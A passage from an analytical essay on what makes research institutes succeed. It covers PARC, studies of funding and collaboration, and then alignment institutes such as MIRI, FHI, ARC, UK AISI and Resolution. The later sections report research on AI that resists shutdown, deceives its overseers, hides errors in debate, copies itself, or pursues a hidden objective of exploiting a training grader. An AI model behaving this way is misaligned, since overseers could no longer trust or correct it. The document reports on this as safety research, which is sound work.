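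Few insiders have spoken publicly about Interval, partly because severance agreements barred many of them from talking, according to Techdirt's *The Story Behind Interval*. In 2010 Allen sued Apple, Google and other companies for allegedly using inventions Interval had patented. He evidently believed that the laboratory had been ahead of its time, but the lawsuit is weak evidence that its research had lasting value, because an appeals court ruled in 2014 that many of the disputed patent claims were too vague to be valid.

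### What Xerox got from PARC

Xerox, which made photocopiers, opened PARC in Palo Alto in 1970 to create "the office of the future". Within a decade its researchers had built a personal computer with windows and icons, Ethernet for connecting computers, and a laser printer. In the usual story, Xerox's managers in the East failed to understand the value of these inventions, and Apple and others made fortunes from them.

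The laser printer is an exception. Gary Starkweather wanted to develop it at Xerox's laboratory in New York State, but his managers were not interested, and he threatened to resign unless they let him move to PARC. According to ETHW, he arrived in 1971 and had a prototype running within ten months. His colleagues there needed a printer that could reproduce the images on their screens. Distance from head office helped him, and Xerox still built a large business on the printer. Digital Tonto's *We Need to Rethink the Myth of Macintosh and Xerox PARC* argues that this one product repaid the cost of PARC many times over.

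Xerox did try to sell PARC's style of personal computer. Its Star workstation, which Liddle's group developed, went on sale in 1981 for about $16,600, while IBM's much simpler PC started at less than $1,600. Copier salesmen could explain a faster printer to an office manager more easily than a network of expensive computers.

Between 1979 and 1998, about 35 companies and other organizations grew out of Xerox's research centers. The business scholar Henry Chesbrough argued that when some of them left, nobody could have foreseen that they would succeed. Several did well only after changing how they made money, and they might never have made those changes inside a copier company. Xerox missed opportunities, but it lost less than these companies were later worth.

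Bell Labs also produced inventions, including the transistor and Unix, that enriched other companies, yet few people call it a failure. An owner can profit from its research even if most of the value goes to others. Suppose a laboratory costs $100 million and its inventions are worth a total of $10 billion to the people who use them. If the owner captures 3 percent of that value, it receives $300 million. If it captures half a percent, it receives $50 million and would have done better to close the laboratory, even though the world benefits just as much.

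PARC was therefore a great success for the world and, if the laser printer estimate is right, a good investment for Xerox. Interval seems to have done little for Allen, and its secrecy limited what it could do for anyone else. ICOT is harder to classify because its funder was a government. If MITI wanted to benefit the world, it was right to give the software away, and Japan's companies also got back several hundred better-trained engineers. But the project failed if the goal was to beat IBM, because Japan's companies declined to sell the machines on which MITI had spent 54 billion yen.

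## Which design features hold up in controlled comparisons?

Comparing ICOT with Anton, or Interval with the Cambridge laboratory, can show that one fault was not enough to make an institute fail, but it cannot measure how much a single feature, such as long-term funding or a shared building, helps or harms. Measuring that requires two groups of scientists who differ in that feature and little else. The 1956 decree that opened Bell's patents allowed such a comparison, as did an asbestos scare, a dictatorship's purge and wartime bombing.

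### Money for people who may fail at first

In the 1990s, HHMI appointed its university investigators for five years at a time, let them change research direction, and seldom dropped them at the first review. Those who lost the appointment got reduced funding for about two more years. HHMI has since lengthened the term to seven years. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of biomedical research, usually funds one specified project for three to five years, and renewal depends heavily on results.

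Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes, who mostly depended on NIH. They gave more weight to prizewinners whose earlier records resembled those of the HHMI scientists, then compared each scientist's work before and after the appointment. They estimated that HHMI's support raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39 percent and the number of papers in the most-cited 1 percent by 96 percent. HHMI's scientists also moved further from their earlier topics.

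The move to new topics is better evidence of risk-taking by HHMI's scientists than the study's often-quoted result about flops, meaning papers that did worse than a scientist's own least-cited earlier work. HHMI's scientists published 35 percent more flops, but they also published 39 percent more papers overall, so the share that flopped hardly changed.

The study's main weakness is that HHMI chose its scientists. HHMI's reviewers may have noticed promise that publication records did not show, in which case some of the difference would have appeared without HHMI's money. HHMI also gave its investigators more money and prestige than most of the prizewinners had, so the study cannot isolate the effect of tolerating failure.

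Kyle Myers and Wei Yang Tham tried to separate the effects of a grant's length from those of its size in *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023). They offered American professors hypothetical grants of randomly chosen length and size and asked how each would change their research. Longer grants made professors more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure, and the effects were small. Most would have given up very little money for extra years. Professors may act differently with real grants, but the survey suggests that much of HHMI's advantage comes from its budget and its choice of people.

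HHMI's investigators kept their university jobs, so this evidence doesn't show that bringing scientists together helps. It supports adding 60 investigators, an option HHMI decided against, at least as much as it supports creating Janelia.

### Laboratories moved by asbestos

In 1997, work began to remove asbestos from the Jussieu campus in Paris, home to a large science university. Over the next 17 years, a separate public body moved the laboratories in five waves, often at short notice and with little regard for which neighbours the laboratories wanted. In *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, Catalini (2018) used 39,527 papers to track which laboratories published together before and after the moves. The moves put 383 pairs of laboratories into the same building and separated 248.

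Joint papers began to increase two or more years after laboratories moved into the same building. If managers had been putting friendly laboratories together, the increase would have started before the moves. Sharing a building raised a pair of laboratories' chance of publishing together in a given year by about 1.5 percentage points, which is 3.5 times the average chance of 0.4 percent. Twelve laboratories make 66 pairs, so moving twelve scattered laboratories into one building would lead about one more pair to publish together each year.

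The increase was clear only among pairs of laboratories that had worked on different topics, perhaps because those with similar interests already met at conferences. But the estimates for the two kinds of pair are imprecise, and the difference between them could be due to chance. When laboratories in the same building did collaborate, their papers were more likely to be in the most-cited quarter, and probably in the least-cited quarter too. Catalini suggests that neighbours can easily try a weak idea together, but can also put more work into a good one.

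Catalini found no statistically significant effect of separation on collaboration, but the study is too imprecise to show that researchers who have met can work apart without loss. In one model, the margin of error runs from a fall in collaboration of about two-thirds to a rise of nearly a fifth. Separated laboratories also gradually stopped citing the same literature, so they lost some common ground.

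The moves did not increase collaboration across the campus as a whole. Laboratories collaborated more with others in the same building, but this did not make up for the collaboration they lost with laboratories elsewhere on campus. A founder who chooses neighbours carefully should get better results than relocations arranged for asbestos removal did, but may also mistake collaboration that has shifted from elsewhere for new collaboration.

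Even brief contact can help scientists start collaborating. Catalini cites an experiment by Kevin Boudreau and colleagues, who randomly assigned scientists at one university to rooms for a 90-minute session to share information about their work. Two scientists in the same room were 75 percent more likely to apply for a grant together. Clancy, who reviews research on innovation in the newsletter What's New Under the Sun, concludes that being near each other matters more for starting a working relationship than for keeping one. This favours the Santa Fe design, at least for finding collaborators, because a workshop costs much less than a permanent job.

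Economists have also measured how much inventors in cities gain from working near others in their field. *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* estimates that inventors produce about 5 percent more patents when they move to a cluster twice as large in the same field (an elasticity of 0.066). The study also found that after Kodak declined, inventors at other employers in its home city, Rochester, became 20.6 percent less productive than inventors elsewhere. Kodak's decline may also have hurt them by reducing the city's customers and investment. These inventors worked for many employers, so the gain could be larger or smaller at an institute that assigns its researchers to one problem.

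### Losing brilliant colleagues

Founders often spend heavily on a few famous scientists, hoping everyone around them will improve. The Nazi government accidentally created a test of this idea in April 1933, when it passed a law expelling Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included the universities. Within two years it had dismissed about 13 percent of Germany's physicists and chemists and 18 percent of its mathematicians. Albert Einstein and John von Neumann were among those who lost their posts.

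Waldinger (2009), in *Peer Effects in Science*, followed the physicists, chemists and mathematicians at all 33 German universities from 1925 to 1938. Scientists who stayed in departments that lost several people did not fall behind those in departments that lost nobody, even when Waldinger counted only colleagues in the same specialty. The published version (2011) reports that even very good scientists had no measurable effect on the output of those around them.

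In the 2009 draft, losing an average coauthor did reduce a scientist's productivity, by about 13 percent in physics and 16.5 percent in chemistry, but only if the two had published together in the previous four years. Many of these coauthors worked at other universities.

The dismissals could have affected the remaining scientists in other ways, such as by freeing money and posts for them, which would hide any harm from losing colleagues. Waldinger checked for changes in funding and incentives and thought they were unlikely to explain his results. It is harder to know whether the results apply today, because German professors of the 1930s discussed their research in frequent letters, and few of them depended on a shared machine or a team of programmers.

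*Peer Effects in Academic Research*, by Bosquet, Combes and colleagues, used a national contest in France that determines where researchers work. Unlike Waldinger, it found that academics benefited from colleagues who were well matched to them in field, age and gender, including those they never published with. The benefit between men was about twice as large as in any other gender pairing. Closer matching may not fully explain the disagreement, because Waldinger had also looked at narrow specialties. The evidence doesn't justify telling a founder that stars never help their colleagues, or assuming that they do.

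The evidence that stars help younger people is better. Another version of Waldinger's paper, also titled *Peer Effects in Science*, found that the quality of a department mattered a great deal to its doctoral students, who did not yet have a network outside their university. Stars also draw people into a subject. *German Jewish Emigrés and U.S. Invention*, by Moser, Voena and Waldinger, found that American patenting rose by 31 percent in the fields of chemists who had fled Germany. The increase came from researchers new to those fields, while the inventors already working in them did not become more productive. An institute that hires a star should therefore give that person students and junior colleagues.

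### People or equipment?

German universities lost scientists to Nazi dismissals and later lost buildings to Allied bombing, so the effects of the two losses can be compared. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) estimates that losing 10 percent of a department's scientists reduced its output by 0.2 standard deviations, while losing 10 percent of its physical facilities reduced output by a quarter as much. Output eventually recovered from the bombing but not from the dismissals.

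Equipment may matter more today. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (2021) describes a study of fires, floods and explosions at research institutions. The study found that scientists who lost specialized equipment or materials produced substantially less research, and their output did not recover. An institute can rebuild an ordinary laboratory with insurance money, but a custom microscope or a collection of samples may take decades to replace.

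### Small teams and the disruption index

Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. They wanted to know whether small teams start new directions more often than large ones, so they needed a measure of disruption. They used an index that looks at how later papers cite a given paper and the earlier work in its reference list:

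$$D = \frac{n_F - n_B}{n_F + n_B + n_R}.$$

Here $n_F$ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, $n_B$ is the number that cite both, and $n_R$ is the number that cite only the references. For example, if 60 later papers cite only the paper, 20 cite both and 20 cite only the references, then $D = (60-20)/100 = 0.4$. A score near 1 means that later scientists treat the paper as a new starting point and cite it without the work it built on, while a negative score means that they usually cite the two together.

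The score does not measure whether a paper was right or important. The 1987 paper on self-organized criticality, the sandpile theory that Horgan criticized, scores 0.86. A 1995 paper reported that a cloud of sodium atoms had formed a new state of matter, and the team's leader won a Nobel Prize for the work. That paper scores –0.58 because people cite it along with earlier work on the same state.

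Wu and his colleagues found that disruption fell steadily as teams grew, with fifty-author papers ranking about 70 percentiles below single-author ones. The pattern also appeared when they compared papers by the same scientist in teams of different sizes, so differences between the people who join small and large teams don't fully explain it. But the type of project could still explain some of it, because scientists choose their teams to suit the project. The same person might write up an odd theoretical idea alone and then join forty colleagues to measure a known quantity precisely.

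Alexander Petersen and colleagues later criticized the index because reference lists have grown longer over the decades, which increases $n_R$ and pushes scores toward zero. Teams have also grown over that period, so large teams can look less disruptive than they are. Comparing papers from the same year avoids much of this problem.

Vincent Holst and colleagues found another fault in the index in 2024. If a database has no references on record for a paper, $n_B$ and $n_R$ are both zero, so a single citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. They were criticizing a different study, which used the index to argue that science as a whole is becoming less disruptive. But the fault could also affect the findings on team size if small teams write more of the short notes and commentaries that have few references.

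The number of authors on a paper is also a poor measure of laboratory size. Janelia's small groups, for example, often publish with other groups and with its project teams.

### Working at a distance

In *Remote collaboration fuses fewer breakthrough ideas*, Yiling Lin, Carl Benedikt Frey and Lingfei Wu (2023) applied the same index to 20 million papers and 4 million patents. About 28 percent of papers scored above zero when the authors worked in the same city, compared with about 22 percent when they were more than 600 kilometres apart. The reason may be that distant coauthors more often shared technical work such as analysing data, while those in the same place were more likely to think up the research together, according to statements about who did what on each paper.

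This result has the same weaknesses as the one on team size. How far apart collaborators work also depends on the project. No single city could have hosted the Event Horizon Telescope, so we can't learn much about whether the telescope's team should have moved closer together by comparing it with two people who worked out a theory at a blackboard.

In *Virtual communication curbs creative idea generation* (2022), Melanie Brucks and Jonathan Levav randomly assigned pairs of people to think up product ideas either in person or by video, first in a laboratory and then with almost 1,500 engineers at a company's offices in five countries. The pairs on video had fewer ideas but were just as good at picking the best one. The tasks were short, and researchers who know each other well may cope better over months. Still, random assignment makes this the most convincing evidence that distance itself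 impairs the early stage of creative work.

Sitting together can also reduce output. Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais studied software engineers at a large American company in *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (2023). Engineers who sat in the same building as their whole team received 22 percent more comments on their code than those with a teammate in another building, and this advantage mostly disappeared when everyone went home during the pandemic. But sitting together reduced how much code engineers wrote, especially the senior ones, who gave much of the advice. An institute of experienced people might therefore lose more output from constant contact than one that trains beginners.

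### Organizations with many discoveries

J. Rogers Hollingsworth and Ellen Jane Hollingsworth used archives and several hundred interviews to compare whole institutions that had made many major biomedical discoveries with others that had made few or none. They identified about 290 such discoveries in twentieth-century Britain, France, Germany and the United States, mostly from prizes and serious prize nominations.

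Of the organizations compared, the Rockefeller Institute in New York had the most discoveries. Organizations with many discoveries tended to be fairly small. They employed people from several disciplines who met often and worked together, and their leaders understood more than one field and recruited well. Organizations with few discoveries were more often large, divided into departments, and managed through many layers.

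The Hollingsworths avoided the most obvious form of survivorship bias by including institutions with few discoveries. Their evidence is still affected by hindsight, because people remember a laboratory's director and lunches more fondly if the laboratory succeeded. Success can also produce some of these features, since a famous institute can choose whom it hires and decide to stay small. The features they identified are reasonable to try, but the study cannot show how many more discoveries an institute would make by adopting them.

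### Why the effects do not add up

A founder can't estimate how much better an institute would be by multiplying the best estimates together. HHMI's support nearly doubled the number of highly cited papers, and sharing a building made a joint paper 1.36 times as likely to reach the top quarter. The product, about 2.7, is meaningless because one estimate concerns all of a scientist's papers and the other only papers that two laboratories wrote together. The two studies also define a highly cited paper differently.

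Even if the outcomes matched, one feature can change the effect of another. Myers and Tham found that longer grants encouraged risk only among professors with tenure. Janelia offers long support without tenure, so that finding may not apply there. A shared building may also have little effect if each scientist needs a first-author paper to get the next job.

Some benefits to one organization are also losses to another. At Jussieu, collaboration rose between neighbouring laboratories while it fell between more distant ones, and a star researcher who moves to a new institute leaves an old one. The new institute's founder may not mind such losses, but a government that funds both institutes should take them into account.

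None of these comparisons varied the choice of problem, though a poor choice caused much of ICOT's trouble. They also mostly measure averages over many papers, while an institute like Bell Labs is famous for a handful of results. A feature that reliably produced 10 percent more good papers would be valuable, but a founder could not use that finding to predict whether an institute would make a breakthrough like the transistor. The evidence is more useful for particular decisions, such as whether to pay for a workshop or a permanent building.

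| Design feature | Strength of evidence | Kind of outcome affected |
|---|---|---|
| Long, generous funding that tolerates early failure | Moderate: similar scientists for comparison, but HHMI chose whom to fund and gave them more money | Highly cited papers; moves to new topics |
| Shared building | Fairly strong, though from one campus: forced moves | New collaborations, with more of the best papers |
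| Short organized meetings | Strong but narrow: a randomized experiment at one university | Joint grant applications |
| Star colleagues for established scientists | Conflicting: no effect in 1930s Germany, some in France | Published research |
| Star colleagues for students | Moderate: dismissals outside the students' control | Success of doctoral students |
| Specialized equipment | Moderate: accidental losses | Amount of research |
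| Small teams | Weak: teams form to suit projects, and the index has faults | Disruption scores |
| Working in person | Strong for short tasks, weak for breakthroughs | Number of ideas; disruption scores |
| Varied specialists who work closely together | Weak: historians judged the features after the event | Major biomedical discoveries |

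## How have independent alignment institutes fared?

A few institutes outside the AI companies have worked on alignment since 2000. They have produced ideas that company researchers still argue about, trained many people in the field, and built tests that companies and governments use. They have done much less to change how companies train their most capable systems. In 2026 the founders of a new institute, Resolution, wrote that none of the existing non-profits for alignment theory had made such a change. The founders know these groups well, but they were also arguing that the field needed another one.

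### MIRI gave up on its own research

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000. At first he wanted to build a superhuman AI as quickly as possible, but he soon decided that it would probably be disastrous unless someone first worked out how to give it safe goals. MIRI became a resident institute in Berkeley, California, with at most a few dozen staff. It spent about $6 million in 2019, mostly from private donors and foundations.

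MIRI's mathematicians wanted a theory of how an ideal reasoner would form beliefs and make decisions, so that engineers could one day design an AI they understood. Standard probability theory was not enough, because it assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, including whether the trillionth digit of π is a 7. A real computer has to guess until it has done the calculation, and so does an AI predicting what another program will do.

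In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI proposed a standard for good guesses, which they called logical induction. They treated the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market:

- Each mathematical claim has a price between $0 and $1. A share in the claim pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false.
- Traders are computer programs that buy and sell at these prices. Suppose the reasoner charges 50 cents for every claim of the form "this digit of π is a 7". Only about one digit in ten is a 7, so a trader who sells these shares makes about 40 cents on each.
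- The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader that runs reasonably fast can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

Garrabrant and his colleagues also proved that a computer program can meet this standard. The program includes more traders each day, limits how much each can lose, and sets prices at which the traders together can gain almost nothing, whatever the truth turns out to be. For example, it learns to price the claims about π at about 10 cents long before it can calculate the digits. But it is far too slow for practical use, and nobody has used it to make an AI system safer.

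Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, reviewed MIRI's earlier papers in 2016 with help from outside academics. It thought MIRI had made limited progress on a research agenda that was unlikely to reduce the risks much, but still gave it $500,000. A year later it promised $3.75 million over three years, partly because an outside expert in machine learning had praised logical induction. In 2023 Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University worked with a MIRI researcher to extend logical induction from beliefs to decisions.

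In 2017 MIRI began a more ambitious project, looking for a new way to build AI that engineers could understand from the start, as an alternative to modern machine learning methods. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, announced in 2018 that it would keep most new results secret by default. He worried that they might help other people build dangerous systems, and thought researchers would work more freely if they didn't have to judge whether each idea was safe to publish.

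In December 2020 Soares reported that the effort had largely failed. Progress had been slower than MIRI hoped, and he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough confidence in the work to make it their priority. Outsiders cannot tell whether the ideas were wrong or three years was too short, because MIRI published so little. As at Interval Research, secrecy also prevented other people from finding a use for the work. The secrecy would look wiser if MIRI had discovered something dangerous, but it has not said that it did.

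MIRI's leaders eventually concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, whoever did it. In January 2024 they made policy and public communication their main work, and the remaining theory team left later that year. Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. The book, which calls for an international halt to superintelligence development, became a bestseller.

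Its sales show that MIRI can get public attention, but they don't show that MIRI's forecast is right. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, wrote in 2022 that he shared many of Yudkowsky's worries but found him far too confident. Christiano thought researchers could learn a lot from experiments on weaker systems, even if they get only one chance with the first really dangerous one.

### Why did Oxford close the Future of Humanity Institute?

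The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University in 2005 to study what might decide humanity's long-term future. He put philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists in one office, where they had few teaching duties. FHI grew from a handful of researchers to several dozen, and in 2018 Open Philanthropy promised it about £13 million.

FHI's best-known work is Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He argued that an AI with almost any goal would have reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off, since both would help it reach the goal. Geoffrey Irving, until recently chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that this basic story still seems right to him. Nobody has been able to test the argument on a superintelligent system.

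Some of FHI's other work was easier to check. In 2021 Owain Evans of FHI and two colleagues released TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of popular myths. The best AI model they tested answered 58 percent truthfully, compared with 94 percent for people, and larger models generally did worse. OpenAI and Meta later reported their own models' scores on the test.

FHI also helped people start careers in a field that barely existed. Allan Dafoe's group on AI policy began there and became an independent think tank, GovAI, in 2021. Bostrom had written about human extinction before FHI opened, and people at MIRI were already worrying about AI, so the central ideas did not depend on the institute. But few philosophy departments would have hired such a mixture of people to work on those ideas.

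Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which was responsible for the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), froze its fundraising and hiring in 2020, according to FHI's closing statement. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on April 16, 2024. In the statement, FHI attributed the closure to growing administrative obstacles. Anders Sandberg, who had worked there for most of its history, conceded in FHI's final report that the institute had put too little effort into its relationship with the faculty.

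Oxford has explained little in public, so most of the published account comes from FHI's side. A philosophy faculty could reasonably have worried about employing many non-philosophers on donations that might stop. Critics outside the faculty also thought FHI's concern for people in the distant future distracted from people alive today. In January 2023 Bostrom apologized for a racist email he had sent in 1996. The email damaged FHI's reputation, but it can't explain the freeze, which started three years before the email became public.

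FHI's closure shows that a large grant can do little to protect an institute whose host university controls hiring. Perimeter did not face this risk because no university runs it. The closure is poor evidence about the quality of FHI's research.

### ARC and the missing diamond

Christiano left OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in Berkeley in 2021. Its theory group has usually had fewer than ten researchers, and donors fund its work. The group looks for training methods that would be safe even in the worst case. One researcher proposes a method, another describes a situation where it would fail, and they repeat the process.

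In December 2021, ARC published its first major report, on how to make an AI tell people what it knows. In one example, an AI guards a diamond, and its trainers watch the vault through a camera. A thief takes the diamond and puts a convincing photograph in front of the lens. The AI may have worked out that the diamond is gone, but the trainers still see a diamond. ARC wants the AI to answer truthfully when the trainers ask whether the diamond is there.

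The trainers could ask thousands of questions to which they already know the answers and reward correct replies. This would reward an AI that reports what it has worked out, but it would equally reward one that says what a person watching the camera would believe. The two give different answers only when the camera footage misleads the trainers. The trainers don't know the correct answers in those cases, so adding more questions of the same sort would not help.

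ARC offered prizes for solutions, received 197 proposals and paid $274,000 for promising ideas, but no proposal solved the problem. Outside researchers also took up the problem, but they did not find a reliable solution either. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues at Berkeley looked inside language models for a signal that, like truth, gives opposite answers to a statement and its negation. Researchers at Google DeepMind showed the following year that other signals pass the same test, including one that tracks the opinion of a character in the text.

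ARC has since worked on predicting a neural network's behaviour from its internal structure. This could help with failures too rare for random testing to find reliably. If a system fails once in a billion uses, a million random tests have only about a 0.1 percent chance of catching a failure. In 2024 two ARC researchers estimated the probability of rare outputs from small language models. Their methods beat random testing, but the method closest to ARC's theory did worse than a fairly standard statistical technique. In 2025 Dávid Matolcsi, who had worked with ARC, described serious obstacles to several parts of its plan.

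A second group at ARC has had more practical influence. Beth Barnes led a team that tested whether AI systems, including early versions of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, could copy themselves and acquire resources. This work required engineers and access to company models, whereas the theory group needed little beyond its researchers' time. The team separated from ARC in 2023 and became METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. ARC kept its theory group, though Christiano left in 2024 to lead AI safety work at the US government's new institute.

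METR is best known for estimating the length of tasks that an AI can complete half the time, where length is how long a skilled person would need. Irving used this as a common measure in his interview with 80,000 Hours, and said that his staff in the British government presented METR's findings to other governments alongside their own. Governments and companies can use METR's measurements to decide when a system needs stronger safeguards, but somebody still has to invent those safeguards.

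### A British team with a fund attached

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which the British government set up in 2023, is independent of AI companies but not of ministers. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project*, it has recruited more than 100 technical staff. Most of them do not work on alignment. Irving writes in *Reflections on AISI* that he eventually spent about 20 percent of his time on alignment and the rest on AISI's other research and advice.

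In 2025, UK AISI said its alignment team planned to sketch "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a system will not cause serious harm. Writing a safety case shows where the argument is missing a step, and the team hoped to turn many of these gaps into precise problems for specialists in fields such as theoretical computer science.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes debate as a method in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a person judges, so that each system has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The safety case holds only if its four main claims are all true: training has made the AI good at debate, an AI that is good at debate is mostly honest, it will stay honest after release, and its users can tolerate occasional errors.

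Barnes had already found a problem with the second claim when she worked for Irving at OpenAI. She asked people to debate physics problems in front of a judge who did not know the answers. Irving told 80,000 Hours that dishonest debaters learned to give long, complicated arguments with a mistake that neither side could find. The honest debater could only say that something was probably wrong, and the liar could demand to know what. If an argument has 100 steps and one error, checking one step at random will miss the error 99 times out of 100.

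The British team's debate series includes a newer method called prover-estimator debate. One AI breaks its argument into smaller claims, and the other estimates the probability that each is true. The second AI doesn't have to find the error, as long as its probabilities leave the first no way to gain by misleading the judge. The team proved that an honest AI can win this game, but only if the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny differences in the probabilities. The proof is a theoretical advance, but nobody knows whether the method would control a superhuman system. Irving says today's models lose accuracy after only a couple of rounds of debate, and he does not think anyone has a good solution to the problem Barnes found.

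AISI also runs the Alignment Project, which funds alignment research outside the institute. It launched in July 2025 with more than £15 million and later grew to £27 million. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and announced the first 60 grants in February 2026. Each grant is worth between £50,000 and £1 million, and they would average £450,000 if the 60 projects shared the whole fund.

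One grant went to economists including Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who study how rules and incentives affect behaviour. They plan to examine, among other things, what happens when designers can make an AI forget. Another went to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who are testing a training method whose results may be easier to predict. Bergemann and Silverstein would probably not have left their professorships to join a small alignment institute, so a grant was a sensible way to get their help. But the recipients are scattered, and many of them have other projects besides alignment. The projects are also too new to judge.

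Some of the money comes from companies whose systems the research is meant to make safer. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the fund, and Anthropic and Microsoft are also backers. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI promises that its gift will not influence the choice of projects. It also argues that companies have no special advantage in many kinds of research and that outsiders may find ideas that do not suit any company's plans. The project's website quotes praise from well-known scientists, but UK AISI lists them as its advisers, so they are not independent judges.

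AISI promised in February that applications for a second round would open in the summer. It now says on its website that a similar program is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. It does not say why, but some of the people who worked on alignment there have left to start a new institute. In October 2026 the government promised AISI another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The article describes AISI's job as testing powerful models before release, so alignment research may get little of this money.

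### Sequent becomes Resolution

In June 2026 Irving and other members of the British alignment team joined researchers from Timaeus, a small alignment non-profit, to found Sequent Research. Two weeks later they renamed it Resolution because a friend's start-up was already called Sequent, as Irving explained in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*.

Timaeus, which began in 2023, applies the work of the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe to neural networks. A network can often perform equally well with many different settings of its internal numbers, or weights. Watanabe's theory, called singular learning theory, measures how much room there is among the good settings. If $V$ is the volume of settings whose error is within a small amount $\varepsilon$ of the best, then roughly

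$$V \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient.

A network with only two weights, $x$ and $y$, each between –1 and 1, illustrates the learning coefficient. If its error is $x^2+y^2$, the settings with an error below 0.01 form a circle with an area of about 0.03. If its error is just $x^2$, then $y$ does not matter, and the settings below that error form a strip with an area of 0.4. The learning coefficient is 1 in the first case and 1/2 in the second. A lower coefficient means the weights can be less precise and the network will still perform well, so the theory treats the solution as simpler.

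Timaeus estimates this coefficient during training to see when a network reorganizes itself. For example, it found changes in small language models around the time they learned to continue patterns from earlier in a text. Watanabe's theorems describe an idealized form of learning, so researchers still have to check how well they fit the methods companies use. Resolution's own assessment is that the approach has practical applications in models with billions of weights. It also admits that the theory might show when to intervene in training without showing what behaviour to aim for. Its founders hope debate and similar methods can supply that second part, which is one reason the two groups merged.

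Before anyone trains a superintelligent AI, Resolution wants good reasons to expect that it will be safe. It will try to prove that certain training methods work under simplified assumptions, though it does not expect to prove safety for real neural networks. It will then run experiments to see how far the results hold in practice. Resolution is also interested in game theory and in ARC's work on predicting what networks do. Irving told 80,000 Hours that Resolution's first research areas would include agent foundations, which MIRI had given up.

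Resolution's founders hoped to raise $100–150 million and employ 40 to 80 people within two years. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that they got $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The $108 million alone is about three times the Alignment Project's entire fund. A later job advertisement on Effective Altruism's site mentioned plans to grow to more than 60 staff in six months.

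Most of the staff will work together in Berkeley, in groups whose directors choose their own research and report to Irving. Resolution argues that separate institutes exchange ideas too slowly. If they exchange ideas every six months and superintelligence arrives in three years, they will have only six chances to learn from one another. This is a reasonable argument for putting people together, but the Paris laboratories that moved into shared buildings took two years or more to publish more joint papers, and Irving thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive within two to three years. Resolution may get results faster than the Paris laboratories did because it can choose people who already want to collaborate.

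The founders are also counting on AI systems to do much of the research. They think theory suits automation better than experiments do, because a computer can check a proof. But a valid proof about the wrong definition is useless, and Resolution says that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. The institute is not confident that automation will work in time. Software that automates alignment research could also help companies automate research on more powerful AI and speed up the development that worries the founders.

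Resolution's team chose not to join an AI company, where they would have had easier access to the newest models. They wanted freedom to pursue unusual theories and to warn the public if they found that alignment was too hard. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, supports this choice. He writes in *Import AI 461* that such organizations improve the chance of finding better methods and can raise the alarm about companies like his. But Resolution still needs the companies to share their best models, and its only funder so far, Coefficient Giving, could close it as easily as Paul Allen closed Interval.

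Resolution may also weaken other institutes, because it plans to hire experienced researchers and doesn't currently intend to train beginners. Its founders acknowledge that this could worsen a shortage of people able to lead new groups. They plan to publish openly and have set aside a small part of their grant for researchers elsewhere.

So far Resolution has announced plans, money and jobs, and the research it cites as support comes from its founders' earlier work. It will be awkward to evaluate because it would count proof that alignment is difficult as a useful result, and a failed method might show that the problem is hard or only that the researchers chose a bad method. Irving described a more easily tested goal to 80,000 Hours. He wants to give companies pairs of training methods, with a proof or small experiment that predicts which will work and which will fail. A company could then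 try both on its own models.

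## Do safety teams inside AI companies work as research institutes?

Resolution's founders gave up easy access to the newest models by staying outside AI companies. A safety team inside a company has that access, and some teams have used it for experiments no outside institute could have run. But the company's executives decide how much computing power the team gets and how long it exists, and OpenAI dissolved its best-known safety team after ten months.

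### What a team gets from its parent

An outsider can usually only send questions to a company's model and read the answers. The company's own researchers can inspect the model's weights and training data, and retrain it. In March 2025 Anthropic published a test of how much this access matters. One group trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit mistakes made by the automated grader used in training. Four other teams then tried to discover the objective. The three that could examine the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. Four teams make a very small sample, but one would expect greater access to help.

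The parent company also supplies computing power and engineers who know how to run large training jobs. If the team finds a better way to make a model honest, colleagues can try it on the next release, while an independent group like ARC must first persuade a company to try it.

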